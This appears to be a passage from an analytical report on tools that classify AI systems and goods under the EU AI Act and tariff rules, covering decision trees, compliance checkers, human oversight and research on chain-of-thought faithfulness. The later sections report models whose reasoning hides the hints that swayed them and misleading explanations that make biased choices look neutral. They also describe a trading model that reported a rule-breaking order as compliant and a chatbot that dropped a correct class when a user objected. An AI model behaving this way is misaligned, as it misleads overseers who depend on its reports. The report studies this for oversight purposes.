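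A branching questionnaire, or decision tree, is a simpler form of these logic programs. Sergot and colleagues describe a decision tree as an optimised collection of rules in which each complete branch is one rule. A tree answers only the question its designers had in mind, while a logic program can also derive other consequences of the law. But a tree is easy to draw, check and put on a web page, and most free tools for the AI Act take this form.

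### Five articles as a decision tree

Researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich built a web-based decision tree for the AI Act's risk classes, and two legal experts checked its logic. *Self-Service or Not?* sets out the tree's questions in nine steps.

| Step | What the user states | Provision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the system is on the EU market, its output is used there or it affects people there | Article 2 | If not, out of scope |
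| 2 | Whether an exemption applies, such as military or scientific use | Article 2 | If so, out of scope |
| 3 | Whether the software has some autonomy and infers its outputs instead of only following fixed rules | Article 3(1) | If not, out of scope |
| 4 | Whether its intended use is on the list of prohibited practices | Article 5 | If so, unacceptable risk |
| 5 | Whether it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under a listed law | Article 6(1), Annex I | If so, high-risk |
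| 6 | Whether its use is on the Annex III list | Article 6(2) | If not, skip to step 9 |
| 7 | Whether one of the four exceptions applies | Article 6(3) | If not, high-risk |
| 8 | Whether it profiles people | Article 6(3) | If so, high-risk |
| 9 | Whether it interacts directly with people, generates synthetic content, recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Article 50 | If so, limited risk, possibly in addition to high-risk |

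Software that only files job applications under the right vacancy reaches step 6 and matches the employment entry. The user then selects "narrow procedural task" at step 7 and answers at step 8 that there is no profiling, so the system is not classed as high-risk. If the vendor adds a suitability score, the answers at steps 7 and 8 change and so does the class, and anyone can see why by comparing the two records.

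The tool can return high-risk and limited risk together, which avoids one of the faults Gasiola finds in the usual pyramid. But like the pyramid, it has no separate place for an exempt Annex III system. In theory, the tree is easy to update. The July 2026 changes to safety components, outside assessments and machinery all fall within step 5, so a maintainer would need to rewrite one question and its list of laws.

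### What 78 practitioners did with the tree

The team tested the tool with employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first round, 11 people each classified an AI project of their own, such as software that spots brawls in video from trains or software that estimates voltages in a local power grid. At least two members of the team watched over a shared screen and sometimes explained a question when asked. Ten of the 11 answered a survey afterwards, and half of them agreed that they felt confident using the tool on their own.

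In the second round, 67 people used the tool unobserved while it logged their clicks. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named step 5, the product-law question. That question depends on about twenty EU laws. The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" differently from the AI Act, so an engineer who knows machinery law well might answer wrongly without hesitating.

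Nobody scored the answers for correctness. The observers in the first round noticed misclassifications but gave no count, and for the 67 unobserved users the team had no correct answers to compare theirs with. The study therefore measures how the users felt and what they clicked on, but not whether the confident half classified their systems better than the rest.

The observers saw several participants go wrong at step 4 by thinking about how someone might misuse their system, when the question was about its intended use. The team attributes this mistake to the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their effects more than types of system. People whose project had a clear purpose answered more confidently than those whose product did many things or was still in development.

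Users opened definitions and worked examples most often, and links to the legal text helped them least. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, yet survey respondents gave the availability of an expert the highest rating. The team recommends an official catalogue of classified examples with reasons for each step.

### Twelve compliance checkers

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest study so far of how good the tools the public can use are. The team searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT, as a software developer might, and found 45 checkers, which they inspected in September 2025. They kept the 12 that were publicly accessible, performed an actual assessment, had a noticeable number of users and followed the final text of the Act.

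Most of the 12 belong to the second position. Six of the 12 are questionnaires that branch according to the answers, and two put the same fixed list of questions to everyone. Two are chatbots, one of them largely scripted. The other two are technical programs, one working from a model's benchmark results and the other from its documentation. The makers include companies, non-profit organisations, universities and the European Commission. The best known, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

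The team wrote six scenarios, one for each main branch of the Act:

- emotion recognition in a workplace, which is prohibited,
- CV screening, which is high-risk,
- an online shop's chatbot, which has transparency duties,
- a company that offers a general-purpose model,
- a spam filter, which carries minimal risk, and
- a model for research only, which is out of scope.

They ran all six through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The shortest reports averaged 46 words and the longest 1,023. All eight tools gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four stated whether the user was a provider or a deployer, and five gave a legal justification. A user who learns that a system is high-risk but not which role applies may take on someone else's duties or miss some of their own.

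The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained at least one hedging expression, such as "may" or "likely", ranging from 34% for the TÜV Risk Navigator to 92% for the consultancy Statworx's Quick Check. The Commission's checker reached 83%. In collections of scientific prose, the rate is between 13% and 23%. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because legal duties often depend on conditions. But hedging was more common for the spam filter (73%), a standard example of minimal risk, than for CV screening (49%). A program that returns the same class every time can still express it so loosely that the user doesn't know what to do. Tao and colleagues propose that reports state the current conclusion, name the unresolved fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplies it.

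Few of the reports included next steps for users. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "need", 168 did not give an instruction. Many stated a duty, such as following the transparency rules, without explaining how to meet it.

The team then checked which of 18 selected articles each of the 12 tools dealt with at all.

| Provision | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
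| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 9 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 5 |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 |
| Registration (Article 49) | 3 |

None of the six branching questionnaires covers Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. That is a fair limit for a tool meant only to assign a risk class, since nobody can check a company's logging or data quality with a few multiple-choice questions. The gap on registration is harder to excuse, because most of the checkers don't mention that providers who use them to conclude that their system is exempt have a duty to register as a result.

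Tao and colleagues generally set no legal ground truth for the outputs, so the table shows what the tools mention but not how often they are right. They do report individual errors, the clearest of which comes from the wording of a question. The TÜV Risk Navigator lists "real-time biometric identification" as a prohibited practice, and selecting it leads to a prohibited result. The Act prohibits only real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. A private company whose biometric system falls outside that ban has to falsely tick "none of the practices mentioned" to continue. The company Trail's questionnaire avoids the problem by including the missing conditions in the question.

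The team found no explicit check of user inputs in any of the 12 tools. A user who misunderstands a term or gives contradictory answers gets a result without a warning. Such checks would be fairly simple to add to a fixed questionnaire. For example, a program can flag the conflict if a user describes the product as a tool for ranking candidates at one step and denies at another that it evaluates people.

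Fixed questionnaires avoid the inconsistency that one of the chatbots showed. Given the same prompt, it wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it again wrongly answered "prohibited", then changed to "high-risk" after the user objected. Its answer might also change if a provider objected to a correct classification. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but changing the model would still change how the tool interprets the law, and the user may never be told.

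Tao and colleagues recommend that a checker validate its inputs, warn the user when the facts are insufficient, and turn obligations into concrete tasks. It should also record the facts, assumptions, decision path and result in a file the user can export, so that someone can rerun the assessment after the facts or the law change. They advise developers to keep a versioned set of explicit rules, each with its legal source, instead of relying on a model's output. They recommend that companies use current tools only for a first orientation.

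### When a model writes the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write them. The system looks for violations of a law and does not assign risk classes, but Article 6 has a similar structure of conditions and exceptions.

GPT-5 turns each provision into a short program with three parts: a condition for when the provision applies, a condition for complying with it, and any effect on other provisions, such as an exception. It also writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions that supply the facts. A verifier then scores the code on five points, including whether the logic is complete and whether each question is concrete enough to answer, and returns it with comments for up to ten rounds. The finished code is reused for every later case.

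When a case arrives, the system expands each checklist question into four, about who acted, what they did, when and where. A much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, answers each one "true" or "false", or "none" if the record doesn't cover it, and the code computes the result from those answers. In one Korean case, an agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but disclosed this only in October 2021. A language model that judged the case directly took the disclosure into account and found no violation. The generated code, which included a question about timing, identified a violation.

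The table gives F1 scores for finding violated articles. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and the Korean cases are 406 real decisions by Korea's privacy authority.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B judging the cases (2026) | AI Act | GDPR | Korean privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges directly | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Best of four other ways to formalise the law | 87.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

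On the AI Act, the small model alone found 96% of the violations, but its F1 score implies that only about three in ten of the violations it reported were real. The code removed most of the false ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters scored 86.0 on the AI Act with the code, which suggests that the rules account for much of the performance once the questions are simple. The AI Act cases are probably the easiest, though. The benchmark behind them mixes court cases with invented vignettes based on official compliance toolkits, and there is hardly any case law on the Act yet. On the real Korean decisions, the scores imply that more than half of the violations the system reported did not exist.

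The advantage shrinks against stronger models. The system was right in 92.0% of cases on a test about US telemarketing rules, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5 alone. On US tax law it reached 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for the best competitor, GPT-5 Mini. These gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The lasting benefit is probably that a lawyer can read the code.

Someone still has to read the generated code. It did not run without the verification loop, but too many rounds made it worse, and its score on the Korean cases was 16.3 points lower at 14 rounds than at ten. Kim and colleagues concede that the loop establishes only that the code is a well-formed decision procedure, not that it preserves the statute's meaning. The Imperial College team described the same difficulty in 1986.

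Missing facts are a problem here too. If the record contains nothing on a point, the system resolves it in favour of no violation, in line with the burden of proof. It treats a fact that the small model overlooked the same way. A reviewer can at least use the list of "none" answers to see which facts to look for.

### Where the interpretation goes

Critics of fixed rules object that someone still has to interpret the law, and that a questionnaire only moves this work into the wording of the questions and the user's answers, where people are less likely to notice it. The TÜV question on biometrics shows how much the wording can decide, and Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025), the printed version of the popular checker, has subtler examples.

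Its question on Annex III names the eight areas but only links to the specific uses. A company with a chatbot that answers staff questions about holiday entitlement could reasonably tick "employment", although Annex III lists no such use. The next question is whether the system poses a significant risk of harm. The hint below it tells the user to answer "no" if one of the four exceptions applies and "yes" otherwise, which is the Commission's reading of Article 6(3). A user who skips the hint will judge the risk of harm for themselves, which is closer to the looser reading. Two users can therefore apply different legal tests to the same question, depending on how carefully they read. The hint for the product-law question ends by suggesting that the user consult a lawyer.

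Only one of these trees, an older one, has been scored for accuracy. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues built it at Delft University of Technology from the draft of the Act and described it in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (2024). It has 20 questions, and the longest path includes 12 of them. Sixteen people who work with AI, seven of them with a legal background, each classified four systems using the draft text and then four others using the tree.

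On systems that the draft itself classifies, such as a spam filter, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 71.9% with the tree. Each percentage comes from 32 answers, so the difference was two correct answers. People who did not know the draft worked faster with the tree, while people who knew it worked more slowly.

The results on agreement are more damaging. Hanif and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The tree raised alpha from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious systems, but alpha fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on four systems that the literature describes as hard to classify. One of these was a device that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some participants answered that it distorts human behaviour and ended at "prohibited", while others saw a benefit to drivers and ended at "high-risk".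 The tree gave the same class for the same answers every time, so the disagreement came from the participants' answers.

Sixteen people are a small sample, and the tree's first question is whether a system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", which hardly anyone can answer as a matter of fact. The Siemens tree has no question this open and might have produced more agreement, but its makers did not measure agreement.

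Supporters of fixed rules can reply that classification always required judgement, and that a decision tree at least records where it is made. If a provider answers that its recruitment software does not profile people, that answer is on record and an authority can check it against the product. Fixed rules can also replace legal terms with facts that a user can observe. A form can ask whether the software produces a score, rank or label for each applicant. The rule then determines whether that counts as profiling, using an interpretation that a lawyer has written once for every user.

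Fixed rules suit a tariff subheading that depends on whether a steel plate is 12 or 6 millimetres thick, but not vague terms such as "essential character" or, on the looser reading, "significant risk of harm". Sergot and colleagues considered rules of thumb that would reduce vague terms to concrete ones, and warned that such rules might not cover every case. For the remaining cases, their form of qualified answer still seems best, as in "the system is exempt, if the task is merely preparatory". A person can then decide whether the task is merely preparatory and sign for that decision.

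The case for fixed rules is weakest when the user wants a particular result, because a branching questionnaire shows which answer changes the classification from "high-risk" to "exempt". Tao and colleagues list tailored answers as a threat, along with leaving out facts and choosing ambiguous descriptions. Better-worded questions do not prevent this, but an audit record of every run, including abandoned ones, would at least show that the answer changed.

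## The case against relying on the confirming person

In both designs, a person finally takes responsibility for the class, either by accepting a model's proposal or by answering the questions that feed a set of rules. Supporters of the third position think this step protects less than it appears to. Their best-developed arguments come from outside product law, where governments have for years used software to score defendants, families and benefit claimants, usually promising that an official would make the final decision.

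### What oversight policies take for granted

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. They are 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He grouped them by their central demand and objected to each group.

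| Central demand | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No important decision by "solely" automated means | 20 | Any nominal human involvement is enough to escape the rule |
| A person keeps the discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | People mostly overrule it in the wrong cases |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | No document defines the word, and what it seems to require is either unhelpful or very hard to achieve |

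Green also expects the problem to persist. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, and he considers it harder to judge a prediction than to make one. The first position depends on the opposite assumption, that checking a classification is easier than finding one.

Which of them is right depends on what the person can check. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a customs broker can read the note to chapter 39 and see whether it supports the proposed code. Green's view fits better when the tool has left out the right answer, as the Chinese tariff system sometimes did.

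Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes a poor algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, all the court's worries about errors and bias apply again. If officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, he argues, they should improve it or stop using it.

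By that standard, the tariff tools tested so far are too inaccurate to use. But when a tool presents three candidates with arguments, the user has to choose among them rather than occasionally veto a proposal. Green's objection applies more directly to a tool that shows one code and a button to confirm it.

### Institutional review

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in two stages before they adopt it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. If the decision needs much judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm should have the larger role,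 because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

Under Green's proposal, the agency has to show by experiment that people decide better with the algorithm than without it. He suggests testing laypeople first, because they are cheap to recruit, and then practitioners. The public or an elected body then reviews the agency's report and can refuse approval. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

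A customs administration could follow this procedure almost unchanged. It might let software decide subheadings that depend on a measurement and leave the vaguer terms to people. A private company has no city council, but it could test whether its own reviewers classify better with the tool. Among the tools described so far, only the Delft decision tree went through such a comparison.

Green wrote before language models entered legal work, and most of his evidence concerns decisions about people in courts, police forces and welfare offices, so it may not fully apply to classifying goods and software. His point about the burden of proof still applies, because a vendor that names human confirmation as the safeguard is making a factual claim that it could test.

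### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, a human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure. The operator then protects the machine much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had inferred it, wrongly, from a tank that stayed full. Newspapers reported the accident mainly as human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging pipes that started it. She finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Coverage focused on the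 pilots, although Airbus already knew that the speed sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

A compliance officer who confirms tariff codes is in a comparable position. The officer did not choose the search software, the number of candidates or the daily caseload, but the officer's name is on the record. If a code turns out to be wrong, the vendor and the employer can both reply that a qualified person approved it. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Under the AI Act, fines for misclassification fall on the provider, which is usually a company, so the individual reviewer is more likely to face consequences inside the firm than in court.

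Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents during the 1980s, and the press blamed the software. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Misclassifications also tend to come to light slowly, often in an inspection years later, so there is time for a fair inquiry. But the inquiry needs an audit record of what the reviewer saw, including the candidates on the screen, and of any notes the tool left out, because a record with only the final class and a signature will lead the inquiry to blame the person who signed.

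### When the reviewer prefers the lower class

The operators in Elish's cases wanted the system to work. But a person who confirms an AI Act classification may prefer the wrong answer, because providers classify their own systems and this person normally works for the provider. A "high-risk" result means far more work than an exemption and may delay the launch. Importers face a similar temptation when neighbouring tariff codes carry different duties.

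The proposed class affects how carefully the person confirming it checks the proposal. A product manager who sees "high-risk" will probably go back over the inputs, look for a misunderstanding and run the tool again, but is likely to accept "exempt" without doing so. Even when everyone acts in good faith, errors that lower the class are therefore more likely to go uncorrected than errors that raise it.

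Rewording the description can have the same effect. Suppose the recruitment software from the earlier example "scores applicants for suitability", and the tool classifies it as "high-risk". The manager changes the text to "organises applications by the recruiter's criteria" and then to "prepares files for a human decision". Each phrase is defensible alone, and the last one resembles the exception for preparatory tasks. A lawyer who heard the third version would remember the first, but a tool that starts afresh each time cannot compare them. In Tao's study, an objection alone was enough to make one of the chatbots change the class.

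The rules limit how far a provider can go, because a system's intended purpose also depends on its advertising and manual. But this deters providers only if an authority reads them.

Authorities will also see only some of the cases. A provider that claims an Article 6(3) exception leaves a document and a register entry, but one that decides its system is not on the Annex III list leaves neither. A provider can therefore avoid attention most easily by omitting the recruitment function from the description, so that the question of an exception never comes up. A classification tool should check a result of "not on the list" at least as strictly as a claimed exception, because it leaves less evidence.

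A confirmation can also go out of date. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a customer or distributor who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. An employer that starts using a filing program to rank applicants might take on those duties without anyone reopening the classification tool.

### What the law requires of oversight

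Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's main rule on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when a system gives recommendations for human decisions.

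Article 14 would not normally cover a classification tool, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III do not include assigning a tariff code to a carpet or a risk class to software. The list does include systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law, so a tool that a court used to decide a customs dispute could be high-risk. A company that used the same tool to classify its own products would have no duty under Article 14.

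Even where the article applies, a person who is aware of a bias may still be swayed by it. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how authorities might test for compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a screen has an override button but not that the oversight works, so Green's argument supports using experiments.

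Article 22 of the GDPR, the other relevant rule, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a human decision at the end of the process matters. SCHUFA is a German company that sells scores predicting whether consumers will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its method secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

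The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court found that the credit score was such a decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, companies could avoid the rule by splitting the process between two firms, and the person would have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank does not know how the score was calculated.

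The result depends on that factual finding about what banks do (commentary in Verfassungsblog, 2023). Hamburg's data protection authority soon drew a parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* notice.

Article 22 normally does not cover product classification either, because it protects individuals from decisions about them, and classification is a decision about a product. A sole trader might try to invoke it if a customs office automatically reclassified their goods, but the outcome would be uncertain. A job applicant rejected by misclassified software has a better claim, but that claim concerns the rejection, not the software's risk class.

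The court's approach is still useful as a test. It looked at how often the bank followed the score rather than who formally decided, and a company can likewise measure how often its reviewers accept the tool's proposals. If they accept 99%, they may be inattentive or the tool may be very good, and the company can only tell which by checking the accepted cases.

### The advice to avoid generative tools

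Gizem Gultekin-Várkonyi, a law lecturer at the University of Szeged in Hungary, goes further than Green. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), she advises lawyers not to use generative AI in legal work unless two problems are completely solved, which she thinks is impossible. Language models invent facts and sources, and their fluent, confident style leads professionals to trust them. Each problem makes the other worse, because a lawyer who trusts the text is less likely to check it for invented material. She concludes that the AI Act's guarantees of explanation and oversight may then have no effect in practice.

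Her leading example is a ruling that a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew in July 2025 because it contained invented quotations and misdescribed cases. She credits the judge with detecting the errors, but according to the headline of the Reuters report she cites, the withdrawal came after lawyers questioned the ruling's accuracy. If so, lawyers with an interest in finding the errors caught what the judge had missed when signing the ruling. An Article 6(4) document lacks that check because no opposing lawyer reads it.

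The advice seems too strong for classification. A program can check whether a tariff code exists and whether a quoted note matches the official text, so made-up codes and quotations are easier to catch here than in a court brief. Gultekin-Várkonyi also demands a complete solution, which human classifiers don't provide either, and she does not compare lawyers who use the tools with lawyers who don't. Her concern about trust is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to tools that follow fixed rules, because a user can rely too heavily on any official-looking result. She also warns that checking a model's work can take longer than doing it by hand, which would remove the main reason for buying the tool.

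### Second reviewers, audits and registers

An independent second review is the most direct remedy. The AI Act contains a model for it in Article 14(5), which generally forbids deployers to act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate review matters because a second reviewer who sees the tool's proposal and a colleague's signature has two reasons to agree. Classifying the product from the original material removes both reasons, but takes as long as it would take an expert without a tool. Companies could limit the second review to proposals where they would gain most from an error, such as an Article 6(3) exemption, and choose a reviewer whose bonus does not depend on the launch date.

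Sampled audits cost less per case. An auditor draws confirmed classifications at random and redoes them. The sample must include cases where the tool and the reviewer agreed, which Zhang's audit of the Chinese system left out. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of codes, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one error about 95% of the time. If they wrongly confirm 1%, the chance falls to about 45%, so a clean sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. This method suits an importer with thousands of products, but a company with three AI systems has too few classifications to sample.

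For such companies, the sample has to come from outside, and a public register makes that possible. When the Commission proposed to end the registration of exempt systems, *Transparency isn't red tape, it's accountability*, a protest post citing the support of 60 civil society organisations, objected that providers could avoid the register by declaring their systems "not high risk", and that the change would save each company €100. The legislators kept the duty, and a recital to the amending law, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Even without the provider's reasons, a competitor or a journalist can compare the claimed exception with the product's advertising.

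Defenders of confirmation can accept all of these measures as supplements to the confirming person, not replacements. An audit finds errors after a company has acted on them, and a register shows only what someone has already decided. A second reviewer has many of the same weaknesses as the first. Besides catching errors, the confirming person has to ask the seller for missing facts, choose between defensible codes and answer to the authority for the choice. Green himself writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight".

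The reply is sound, but it means a company should not count the confirmation as its check against error until it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch. For an importer, the sampled audit is probably the best check to pay for first, because it measures this and also finds mistakes. A small AI provider would get more from one reviewer outside the product team who reads the website before seeing the tool's answer.

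## Does the displayed reasoning show how the result was reached?

A tool that proposes classifying recruitment software as "high-risk" normally shows some reasoning beside the proposed class. That text may be a log of the steps the software executed, text a language model generated while working on the case, or a justification the model wrote after the class was chosen. The three can look identical on screen, but an auditor can rely on each for different things.

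### A log, working text and a justification

Ordinary program code writes the log as it runs, recording the user's answers, the rules applied, the searches run and the tariff notes included in the prompt. If nobody has altered the log, it proves that these steps took place. For a fixed-rule tool, this is a complete account of how the answers led to the class, though it can't show that the answers were true. If a language model does part of the work, as in the six-stage tariff workflow, the log doesn't record how the model reached its output. It can prove that the note excluding dolphins from chapter 3 was in the prompt, but not that the note affected the answer.

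The working text, which researchers call the chain of thought, is what a model generates before its answer. The model uses this text as input when it generates the answer, so the text can affect the result, and a reader can often find a misread fact or an abandoned alternative in it. But much of the computation takes place in the model's internal numerical states and never appears as words, so the working text can't prove that the reasons it gives determined the classification.

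Some tools have no working text to show because developers are wary of releasing it. One reason is that competitors could train their own models on it, as Davies and Bearman point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Developers may release a summary instead, but Li, Ma and colleagues warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) that a summary can drop hedges and changes of mind, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A tool that displays a summary should label it as one.

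A justification written after the tool has chosen a class gives an auditor an argument for that class. The auditor can check each claim in it against the product and the law, but it is hardly evidence of how the tool reached the class. The same model could probably also write a fluent defence of "minimal risk" for the recruitment software if asked.

### Experiments with planted hints

Most experiments on faithfulness add a cue that should not affect the model's answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the cue when the answer changes. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, giving models hard reasoning questions with an added bias, such as a suggested answer attributed to an authority. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the answers moved towards the bias and the explanations never mentioned it.

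Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the reasoning itself in four tests on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how they asked for an answer without the reasoning, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, and replaced it with meaningless filler. An answer that stays the same despite inserted mistakes or filler probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Young reports that the results varied widely from task to task. A tool's reasoning could therefore be faithful for tariff headings and unfaithful for the exceptions in Article 6(3).

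Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. It added six kinds of hint to exam-style multiple-choice questions, including the user's own opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and an answer the model had supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor can't assume that longer reasoning is more faithful. In another experiment, training made the models exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

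Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 newer models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

A rough keyword count in the same study is more useful to someone building a classification tool. By that count, the working text acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answer shown to the user did so in only about 28.6%. A tool that keeps only the polished explanation therefore discards the better evidence of how the result was reached.

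All of these percentages depend on how the researchers score the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A vendor's claim that its tool's reasoning is "90% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also publishes the scoring method.

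### Retrieved documents and realistic cases

The hint experiments mostly put the hint in the user's question, but a classification tool retrieves much of its material from product manuals and websites. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 downloadable models a question on which opinions differ and a hint about which answer the user would prefer. The hint appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a document that a software tool had returned.

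When a model's answer followed the user's preference, its reasoning text was less likely to mention the decision to follow that preference if the evidence of it came from a retrieved document. This was true of all 15 models, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference for only seven of them. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

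These were questions of opinion, and a legal classification leaves less room for pleasing the user. Still, a brochure that calls the product "a simple assistant for busy recruiters" could lead a tool to propose a lower class without appearing in the tool's displayed reasoning.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using ordinary cases without planted hints. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an employee will leave a company, and explain each answer. A second model then predicted what the first would answer for a similar employee, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reflects what drove the first answer, the prediction should improve. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

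(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations also helped more than those written by other, stronger models, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides.

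However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. The rate was 7.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it intervened. A reader of the first explanation would have believed that the model was following a neutral principle, but it was not.

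The misleading explanations tended to involve facts that mattered to the task. In a test about predicting income, they were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education. A classification tool's explanations might likewise be most misleading about the facts that decide the class.

Newer commercial models may reveal less about their reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought. It can also do far more without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic's own tests still find unfaithful reasoning, though less often in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of faithfulness tests.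 A vendor that switches to a newer model may therefore get more accurate classifications but less informative reasoning, and won't find out from the developer's documentation.

### A second model that reads the first model's rationale

Some tools use a second model to check the first one's proposal, and their builders have to decide whether the checker should see the first model's reasoning. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReguSim*, a simulated stock market where code accepts or rejects each order under fixed rules. Every order therefore has a known right answer, which AI Act classifications seldom have.

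The trading model had to explain each order and state whether it complied. In one recorded order, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, beyond the daily limit of 10%. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules, although the order broke the limit it had just cited.

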